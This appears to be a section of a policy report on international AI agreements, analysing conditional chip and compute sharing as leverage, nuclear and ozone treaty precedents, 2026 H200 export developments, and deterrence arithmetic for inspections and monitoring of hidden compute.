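Inspections give State B little reason to comply if a detected breach has no consequences, even if the inspections protect every unrelated secret. Making technology cooperation conditional on compliance adds a penalty, such as losing the chips that State B buys or rents from State A.

The loss deters State B only if it wants the chips, expects a finding to stop the supply, and cannot keep or replace most of what it would lose. Let V be the value State B places on the whole benefit, k the fraction it keeps after the supply stops, and r the fraction it could replace from other sources. Its loss is

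L = V × (1 − k − r).

Suppose the chips are worth $10 billion to State B. If they all arrive on the first day, k is close to 1 and State B loses almost nothing by cheating on the second. If a quarter have arrived and State B could replace another quarter with its own chips, it loses $5 billion by cheating. Whether that loss is enough to deter cheating also depends on the chance of detection and on what State B would gain.

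State B must also expect to keep the chips if it complies. If State A might stop the supply over an unrelated dispute, State B can't protect its chips by being honest. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that leading AI states could break their promises. A country that had planned on the help could then be more vulnerable than before.

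### What a state keeps after a cut-off

Dennis and colleagues divide the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. How a supplier delivers a benefit matters more for deterrence than which kind of benefit it is.

| Form of benefit | Example | What the state keeps | Main weakness as leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time transfer | A model's weights, or a single large shipment of chips | Everything | None of the threat remains after delivery |
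| Instalments | Chips delivered every month | All the chips delivered so far | The threat weakens as the stock grows |
| Metered access | Rented computing abroad, or a model used over the internet | The results of past use | The supplier can cut access for unrelated reasons |
| Trade open only to compliant states | The right to sell AI products in members' markets | Past earnings | Many governments have to enforce it |

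*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) raises the problem of a state that defects and keeps the computing power and model weights it has received. Weights are the worst case because a state can copy them the day they arrive and use them indefinitely.

It is less clear whether states could usefully stockpile chips. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that they can't, because new generations make old chips uncompetitive within years or even months. That is a good argument about commercial competition, but old chips can still be used to reach a given dangerous ability. A cluster of 100,000 chips that performs 10^26 operations in 29 days will still do so in four years. If a dangerous ability needs that many operations today and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, the old cluster will by then reach it in less than two days.

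Metered access avoids this problem. The simplest version is rented time in a data centre outside the recipient's territory. Belfield also describes chips with a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed, cryptographically signed licence. If the supplier withheld the licence, the chips would slow down or stop. However, a state with physical possession of the chips could try to bypass the licence check, and Baker and colleagues judged that attackers could probably hack the security features in existing chips.

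Governments can switch access to a model off and on quickly. In 2026 the United States imposed a licence requirement on a specialised American frontier model, then exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On 1 July, users abroad regained access to a related, more widely used model, with tighter guardrails. None of these changes required recovering a shipment or sending an inspector. The episode also shows foreign customers how exposed they are to US government decisions.

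### Who would certify compliance

Several authors have proposed making AI trade or technology depend on compliance. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies. It would check that a state had adopted the agreed safety standards in law and could enforce them. One possible standard would require licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.

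Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell chips to those states. Shipping works in a similar way. The International Maritime Organization audits states but cannot punish them, while ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short.

A state that stops trading with a violator loses business, so each state would like the others to go first. Trager and colleagues suggest making trade bans on violators a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with a violator would risk its own certificate. They concede that if one important market left, other states could drop the rule one after another.

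They cite a 2022 study of international treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The comparison can't show that trade provisions caused the success, because governments may accept them mainly when they already intend to comply. The plan also leaves out AI built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services, so it could support the rule that Northgate's training runs be declared, but not the limit on what State A's army may have.

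The first members under O'Keefe's proposal would be the United States and its democratic allies, which in 2024 supplied more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and deny dangerous technology to outsiders. Experts from an international body would inspect members, members would assess one another, and powerful states would add their own intelligence. A compliant state could choose among subsidised AI models, computing capacity, training and cash. A violator would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and software.

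Expulsion is too severe for a late declaration, and members would probably hesitate to use it against a large ally. O'Keefe also admits that the plan works best when private companies do most of the development, because governments may be less willing to police their own AI projects.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safeguards and check compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency found compliant. A state that lost access could regain it by correcting the problem.

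This plan needs few participants because many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries. Belfield thinks China would probably stay out at first, but argues that the agreement would give China a way to get the current restrictions loosened. China would have to trust an agency made up of American allies to certify it fairly.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an agency, but starts with an agreement between the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories. Chips would report their computing directly to the agency. Members would get technical support, and outsiders would lose access to high-end hardware. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Okolo, Reis and colleagues, combines a share of AI's economic gains, technology transfer, and limits on the spread of dangerous abilities.

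| Proposal | Who certifies | What compliant states get | What a violator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new international organisation | Trade in AI products and chips, and help with monitoring companies | Its certificate, and the trade that depends on it |
| O'Keefe | International inspectors, other members and national intelligence | Chips, software and a choice of other help | Membership |
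| Belfield | An International AI Agency | The right to import advanced chips | New chips, and perhaps the use of licensed ones |
| *Keep the Future Human* | An agency that receives reports from the chips | Advanced hardware and technical support | Its place in the agreement, and so its hardware |

A state that makes its own chips can escape most of these penalties. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, and acknowledges that a chip-making state could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. If it did, the other side would no longer restrain itself. The paper argues that major powers would stay if they expected to lose more security from the agreement's collapse than they could gain by defecting. States A and B are in that position, so chips or trade could only add to each state's main reason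 for complying.

### What four earlier bargains achieved

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promises peaceful nuclear cooperation to states that give up nuclear weapons. Exporters must require IAEA safeguards on nuclear material and the equipment used to process it. Nearly every country has joined, and few members have tried to build a bomb, but nobody knows how much of this is due to the promise of reactors and training.

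Suppliers have applied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's condition loosely. The IAEA gives technical aid to its own member states, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which the main exporters belong, exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not open all their nuclear work to inspection.

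The IAEA's board suspended 22 technical aid projects in Iran in 2007, but Iran went on enriching uranium. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes help with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry as an incentive to join the IAEA and the OPCW. It also notes that Syria lost some of its rights under the chemical weapons treaty after using such weapons. Technical help may help persuade a country to join, but a government that has decided it needs a weapons programme values that programme far more.

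The Agreed Framework of 1994 offered North Korea much more. North Korea froze a small working reactor, two larger ones under construction and its plant for extracting plutonium, and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

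The oil was a recurring benefit, since North Korea burned each delivery and needed the next. The consortium also would not deliver key nuclear parts for the reactors until North Korea had satisfied the IAEA about its 1992 declaration.

The freeze lasted eight years, and the two larger reactors never operated. But oil deliveries were often late, and the consortium did not pour the first reactor's foundation until August 2002. North Korea had meanwhile begun a secret effort to enrich uranium, which the framework's inspectors were not monitoring. The United States confronted North Korea about the effort that October, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries.

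North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It still had about 8,000 used fuel rods, which the plan had left in the country under seal. It used plutonium from them for weapons and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Stopping the oil had penalised the uranium programme, but it also ended the freeze on plutonium. A better agreement would have required the rods to be shipped out early and the inspectors to stay during any suspension of benefits.

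Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before receiving sanctions relief. It also agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, to limit its centrifuges, and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years (weapons usually need about 90%). In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed the first steps, the United Nations, the European Union and the United States lifted their main nuclear sanctions.

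The deal also had an unusual procedure, called snapback, for restoring the UN sanctions. Any participating government could report a serious breach to the Security Council. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Russia and China therefore couldn't use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

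The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, arguing that the terms were too weak and did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran was still complying at the time, according to IAEA reports. It began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, as Wasil and colleagues recount, after American sanctions had taken away much of what it had gained. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

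Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, although Iran, Russia and China called their return legally invalid. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and they could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

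The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked as its designers intended, but by 2025 the threat of it could deter very little. American sanctions already kept many foreign companies out of Iran, so the return of UN sanctions removed only part of the foreign business that remained. Iran had also learned that it could comply and still lose the benefits.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a better record. From 1990, members stopped importing these chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later restrictions covered products such as refrigerators and exports to those countries. Members could exempt an outside country if they found that it was following the rules. A fund created in 1990 helped developing countries pay to comply.

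South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992, partly to avoid losing markets. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals. The trade measures worked alongside funding, longer deadlines for poorer countries, and substitutes that industry could make at a reasonable cost. Smugglers still supplied some buyers in the 1990s.

The Montreal Protocol offers some support for Trager and colleagues' plan, but customs officers can stop a refrigerator more easily than an AI model sent over the internet. States A and B would also sacrifice more than a cooling chemical with a ready substitute, since each might have to give up a military advantage that its rival could be seeking in secret.

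### When help feeds the programme

The main objection to conditional cooperation is that the recipient may use the help to build what the agreement restricts. India did so with a reactor that Canada supplied in the 1950s for peaceful purposes. The United States provided heavy water, which the reactor needed to run. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in May 1974 in its first nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

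Canada had obtained a promise about how India would use the reactor but no right to inspect it regularly. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India, which delayed India's civilian power programme. But India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. In the formula, k was large for the reactor and much smaller for the continuing help with power stations.

Statistical studies have examined whether India was typical. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that states that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to obtain the bomb, especially if they faced military threats. The link held even for training and ordinary reactors.

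Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They distinguished aid for the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) from aid in fields such as medicine and farming. States that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is a concern for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA's bargain, because the agency was also inspecting the states it aided.

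Both studies are observational. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, especially with the fuel cycle, so the ambition may have led to the request rather than resulted from it. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this statistically, but only a few dozen countries have ever seriously considered nuclear weapons, so a few doubtful start dates can change the results.

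In a published exchange with Fuhrmann in 2010, Christoph Bluth objected that states seek nuclear weapons mainly for security, and that civilian help does not explain the decision. Another participant, Matthew Kroenig, had found that the danger came from sensitive help, such as bomb designs or plants for making weapons material, and not from civilian help in general. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argued that a nuclear energy programme increases a state's technical ability to build a bomb, but makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more damaging, because they threaten the state's power supply.

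Miller makes the strongest argument for conditional cooperation, which is that the help itself creates the dependence that makes sanctions painful. The evidence as a whole suggests offering finished goods and services that need continuing supply, and being much more careful with the means of production. For AI, that favours offering online access to a medical model rather than chips, and chips rather than the machines that make them. The distinction is less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. A radiotherapy machine can't enrich uranium, but a general-purpose model that writes hospital software may also help plan a network attack.

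Sharing technology can also speed up a race even if none of it is diverted to the armed forces. Dennis and colleagues describe models of competition in which shared technology narrows the gap between two rivals. A state that was too far behind to compete may then decide it has a chance.

### Chip exports to China in late 2026

Advanced chips are the benefit the United States could most easily offer China. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, after years of refusing them almost automatically. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening rules.

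Washington approved ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Nvidia told investors, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping chips of the H200's generation to China. Its sales of these chips to China were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

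Beijing had little interest in the H200, but Chinese companies, whose need for computing was growing, wanted it. The government wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. In late 2025 it was already considering letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Some American officials favoured sales, hoping to slow China's progress towards making its own chips. An arms-control agreement binds the government, so the deterrent effect of withholding chips depends on how much Beijing values them, and it seems to place a low value on the H200.

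The way these chips would reach China weakens the leverage further. If all 600,000 arrived at once and worked as one cluster, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five days, and they could not be recovered after a later finding. Releasing 25,000 a month would spread the deliveries over two years, but after only four months China would have 100,000, enough to complete such a run in 29 days.

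The United States would also have trouble knowing how China used the chips. Ansari points out that export controls rely on being able to check who uses the chips and for what after a sale, but don't provide a way to do so. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that governments could introduce within about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and for what. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes tightening controls only on chips that are easy to smuggle or misuse. That might make the chips safer to sell, but the sale would still not depend on a finding about China's conduct.

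Rented computing looks like better leverage. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in foreign data centres. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that the rule also restricts shipments to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the rule "sets everyone back in China".

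Lau's reaction suggests that Chinese companies value this access, and the supplier can end it without recovering any chips. But the United States restricted it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and did not offer to restore it in return for any arms-control commitment. China therefore had no way to keep the access by complying with an agreement or regain it by joining one.

Repeated cut-offs also lead buyers to look elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restrictions without a legal, monitored alternative push demand into unsupervised channels. It cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), an expert comment published by WiredGov, expresses doubt that hardware controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI.

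Chip access is too weak an incentive to secure an agreement alone, but it could still be part of one that Beijing wanted for other reasons. The more openly Washington uses chips as leverage, the more reason Beijing has to fund its own chips, even if they are worse.

### A staged offer for States A and B

Suppose State A makes the better chips and State B has a large market for AI services. State A could rent computing to State B's civilian companies, and State B could let State A's companies sell to its hospitals, banks and factories. Each state would then have something to lose by violating the agreement. If only State A made an offer, the arrangement would give State A no reason to comply.

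| Stage | Condition | State A provides | State B provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both have filed complete declarations and admitted inspectors for six months | Rented use of 20,000 chips in a third country | Three-month licences to sell AI services to hospitals |
| 2 | A further year without a finding of breach, and one independent capability assessment in each state | Rented use of 100,000 chips | The same licences for banks and factories |
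| 3 | Two more years without a finding of breach | Up to 10,000 chips for use inside State B | One-year licences |

The first stage is deliberately small. The 20,000 chips could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations a month. A company in State B would therefore need about five months to pass the declaration threshold with them, and State A could stop renting them out at any time before then. State A could also compare its own record of the company's computing use with State B's declaration.

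State B would worry that State A could copy its companies' models, so the chips should be in a jointly guarded data centre that does only civilian work.

State A would sell chips only in the last stage of the offer because it couldn't take them back. It would sell at most 10,000, which would need about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations. If engineers develop a licence lock that both states trust, State A could safely sell more. State A would not offer model weights or chip-making machines at any stage.

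The rules for stopping and restarting cooperation must be as clear as the stages. A late filing would only postpone the next stage. If the commission ordered a retest, each side would keep what it already had. If a test result met the agreed standard for a breach, the violator would lose its benefit within two days, without a vote in the commission, which might deadlock. A state that corrected the breach and passed a new test would return to its previous stage within 30 days.

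Declarations and inspections would continue during a suspension, so that a state couldn't use it to escape them as North Korea did. A state that cut off a compliant partner, as happened to Iran, would have to pay. Each state could deposit $1 billion with a bank in a third country and forfeit $10 million to the other for every day it withheld a benefit without a finding of noncompliance. The deposit would last 100 days. It would compensate the other side for part of its loss, but it wouldn't stop a determined government from leaving.

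Renting 100,000 chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. Losing access to them might make State B's ministries careful about small violations, but it would not stop a government that expected to win a war with a secret model.

The same rules would have applied to State A when its army's undeclared harness took a model over the limit. State A's companies would have lost their licences in State B within two days. State A's government could have got the licences back by returning the army to the old harness and passing a new test. Northgate and its competitors would have lost sales over a decision they had no part in, so they would have had good reason to press the army to hurry.

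## How much monitoring is needed to deter cheating

The threat of losing licences or rented chips deters a government from cheating only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to catch it and carry out the threat. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections gives no value for p_min, the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating, but simple arithmetic can provide one.

### The deterrence condition

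Let G be State B's gain if it cheats and nobody stops it, and L its loss if State A detects the cheating in time and responds. Both are relative to complying, which counts as zero. Let d be the chance of timely detection and r the chance that State A then responds. State B loses L with probability d × r and otherwise keeps G, so it can expect cheating to bring

(1 − d × r) × G − d × r × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which is when

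d × r > G / (G + L).

Suppose G is 10, L is 30 and State A is certain to respond to a breach it detects. The probability of detection, d, must then exceed 10/40, or 25%. State A can deter cheating even if it would miss most breaches, because State B would lose three times as much if caught as it would gain if not. Inspectors had to open 59 server racks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, but opening six gives a 26.5% chance, which is enough here.

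The chance of detection rises with each additional month, as it does with each additional rack. If State A has a 5% chance of detecting the breach each month, its chance is 22.6% over five months and 26.5% over six, so it needs six months.

State A can also change what State B stands to gain or lose. If State A also withdraws cooperation worth 10, L rises to 40, the requirement falls to 20%, and five months are enough. If it instead strengthens its networks so that a secret attack tool is worth only 5 to State B, the requirement falls to about 14%, and four months are enough.

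Doubt about whether State A will respond raises the required chance of detection. If State B expects State A to respond to only half the violations it detects, the original requirement doubles to 50%, which takes 14 months to reach at a 5% chance of detection per month.

The monthly calculation is based on an independent 5% chance of detection each month. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that none of State A's methods can find the hidden site, and that otherwise they have a 10% chance of finding it each month. The chance of detection in the first month is still 5%, but the cumulative chance after six months is only 23.4%, and it can never exceed 50% however long State A looks.

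Complying isn't always free, either. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that inspectors with limited resources can't watch everything, so some models allow for false alarms as well as missed violations. If c is what State B expects to lose by complying, the requirement becomes

d × r > (G + c) / (G + L).

A 10% chance that State A wrongly punishes a compliant State B makes c equal to 3 and raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 25% to 32.5%. State B's fear that State A is cheating also raises c. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that weak monitoring gives states a reason to cheat first. If fear of cheating by State A adds another 5 to c, the required chance of detection rises to 45%. Poor monitoring therefore makes detection less likely and also increases the chance of detection needed to deter cheating.

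### Detection in time

The response window is the time between detecting a breach and the point when nobody can counter the violator's advantage. Suppose State B's secret model would give it such an advantage eight months after work begins, and State A needs two months to respond. State A then has six months to detect the breach, and its 26.5% chance of doing so is just enough to deter State B. If State A's ministries need three months to respond, only five are left for detection, and cheating becomes worthwhile even though State A's monitoring hasn't changed.

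Governments have long judged treaties by a standard of this kind. The United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if the government was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). In a 1985 SIPRI study, Allan Krass concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that only this standard could keep a verification system workable.

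Krass also explained why governments argue about what the standard requires. People who thought small changes in the balance between large nuclear arsenals didn't matter could tolerate small undetected violations, but people who valued even a slight superiority could not. States A and B would have the same argument about a military model that succeeds in 13% of attempts instead of 10%, and better monitoring would not settle it.

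The nuclear record is encouraging but does not give a value for d. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three purposes: preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning tests. Those systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Their weaker predecessors missed several. However, any undiscovered violations would be missing from this record, and a government deciding whether to cheat would want to know how many there were.

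### Choosing when and where to inspect

If State B cheats, it will choose the time and place where it least expects an inspector. An average detection rate of 25% is therefore not enough if State B can work out which months are safe.

Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector tries to catch someone who plans around the inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first arms-control studies of this kind to the 1960s, when the main concern was a ban on nuclear tests. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, researchers added the statistics of measurement error, because inspectors now had to account for nuclear material.

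No fixed plan works for long in an inspection game. If State B always complies, State A has a reason to save money by not inspecting, and State B can then cheat. If State A always inspects, State B complies and the inspections seem wasted. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) describes the typical solution, which is for both sides to randomise their choices.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the probability of inspection at which a party gains nothing by cheating. If complying is worth zero whether or not an inspector comes, this probability is G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating when not inspected and L is the loss from cheating when inspected. If L is three times G, the probability is 25%.

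Choosing which sites to inspect is the easier half of the problem. Suppose State B has ten similar data centres and could cheat at any of them. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 30% chance of picking the one where it cheats, which is enough to deter it if a visit always exposes the cheating. If they always visit the three largest, State B can cheat at any of the others without risk. Sites where State B could gain more by cheating should have a higher chance of a visit. With L, the loss from being caught, still at 30, a site where cheating is worth 20 needs a 40% chance of a visit, and one where it is worth 2 needs only about 6%.

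Timing inspections is harder, because State B can count them. Suppose a forbidden run takes one quarter of a year, an inspection in that quarter always exposes it, and the treaty allows State A one inspection a year. After that inspection, State B can cheat undetected until the new year. By von Stengel's method, State A should inspect in each of the first three quarters with a probability of one in seven, and in the last quarter with a probability of four in seven. Even against this schedule, State B's best plan is to comply while the inspection is unused and cheat if State A uses it early, which gives State B an expected gain of about 4.3.

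State A can deter cheating with almost the same number of inspections if the treaty fixes the odds of an inspection instead of the number. Each quarter, State A could draw lots with a 26% chance of inspecting, whatever happened in earlier quarters. It would average about one inspection a year, and State B could expect to lose by cheating in any quarter. Von Stengel suggests an agreed frequency of this kind, with a public device for the draw, as an extension of the model. But the number of inspections would vary from year to year. About 30% of years would have none, and about 6% would have three or four, which State B might call harassment.

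State A gains by announcing the odds in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for an inspector announcing a strategy and committing to it. In von Stengel's version, the inspector uses the same odds as before, but the other side complies for as long as inspections remain. State A would have to publish the odds, keep each date secret until the draw, and let State B check that the draw was honest. Without that commitment, a finance ministry would eventually question paying for inspections of a rival that never seemed to cheat.

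### How growing compute shortens the response window

The chance of detection and the time available for it can both change. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips needs about 290 days for a run of 10^26 operations. If State A has a 5% chance of detecting the run each month, it has about a 39% chance of detecting it before it ends. If State B can hide 20,000 chips, the run takes 145 days and the chance falls to about 22%, which is too low to deter State B.

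A larger hidden site is easier to find, which partly offsets the advantage of a shorter run. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a cheat needs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that as the compute needed for a breach shrinks, finding hidden chips will fail before tracking new chips or stopping misuse of monitored ones. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them but had identified the buildings that house only 15%, although it was looking only for large sites.

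*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes, which become more likely to succeed if the technology that helps them improves faster than the technology that detects them.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* how growing compute could end an agreement that both sides want. Gan imagines two countries that stop making their best AI more capable but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes capability work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because at first 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes.

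Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power from the start. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. The visible gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout the pause.

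Gan measures the response window from the start of the secret work, so the window includes the time needed to detect that work. In the main example, the leader can restart its own programme immediately, and the window equals the time the follower needs to catch up.

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Compared with a mutual pause, a country gains 0.7 if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, because both countries then race. Deterring cheating therefore requires a detection chance of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, within the window. At the start, when the window is 12 months, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a secret programme is enough.

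As the window shrinks, monitoring has to detect cheating faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, spending 1.5 buys monitoring that takes 18 months on average to find a secret programme, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

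| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Average time in which monitoring must find a secret programme | Payoff from cooperating after paying for monitoring (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months | 0.70 |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last 31.8 months. The planned 36-month pause is then so close to ending that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin, because it would need a window of 13.8 months and the follower's is only 12. Slow government also shortens the agreement. Cooperation lasts 14.8 months if the leader needs one month to restart, and 10.9 months if it needs two.

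A follower that is six months behind, as in the main example, but has as much compute as the leader catches up sooner, in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the original price of monitoring, but one could begin at half that price. This case probably describes States A and B better than the main example does, because both have advanced AI industries.

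Raising the follower's safety research to the leader's level, and verifying it, would extend cooperation to 25.5 months. The extra safety makes cooperation more valuable to both countries, so they can pay for more monitoring.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan based the payoffs on invented values for survival and strategic control, the chances of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumes that the window for detecting cheating by the leader is 12 months and that every finding is true and public. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts only 12.4 months. The result that seems most likely to hold with different numbers is that growing compute leaves less time to respond even when the gap in capability doesn't change.

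The follower may also gain nothing by catching up. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. Catching up matters only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for instance to attack.

The price of monitoring covers staff and equipment but leaves out the risk that a rival learns from inspections where to strike. Including that risk would shorten the agreement. If the harm from this exposure equaled what each country pays for monitoring, the effect would be the same as doubling the price, and no agreement could begin.

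Monitoring that deters a rational government gives little protection against one that cheats anyway. At Gan's threshold for deterrence, a secret programme succeeds 68% of the time. Limiting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries are willing to buy.

Gan also shows how fear of a race can remove the threat that deters cheating. In an alternative calculation, racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting. With no credible response, r is zero, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is less dangerous, which makes the threat to race credible. Cooperation then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so the agreement would be weakest just after both countries signed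 it.

### What the arithmetic cannot settle

Nobody knows the size of the gain, G. State B's generals might believe that a secret model would let them disable State A's power grid in a crisis, or they might doubt that it would work outside a simulation. If L is 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is about 14% when G is 5 and 50% when G is 30. State A can't observe which figure State B believes, and State B's leaders may disagree among themselves.

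The two states may also disagree about L. State A may think that ending cooperation and rearming would cost State B 30. State B may expect State A's own companies to demand that trade resume within months, and put the loss at 10. State A would then calculate that a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but State B would be deterred only if it expected a 50% chance. State B decides whether to cheat based on its own estimates of L, d and r, so a secret detection method does not deter it until it suspects that the method exists.

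A lasting advantage is a harder problem because it could put the winner beyond punishment. If State B values such an advantage at 300 and still expects to lose 30 if State A catches it in time, deterrence needs a detection chance of 91%. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this case. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, with continued cooperation worth 1, q the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and v the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable when

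W × (1 − q) × v < 1.

With W at 1.5 and q at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if v is above 74%. Fast detection keeps v close to 50%, since the other side can join the race almost at once, so this agreement looks fairly safe. But if W is 2, the threshold drops to 56%. Aarne and Petrie estimate that W could be between 2 and 10 for a state that values each extra piece of territory or wealth as much as the last. At 10, the threshold is 11%, and even immediate detection would not deter cheating. The model also treats losing to a rival and a catastrophe for everyone as equally bad, which probably makes agreements look more stable than they are.

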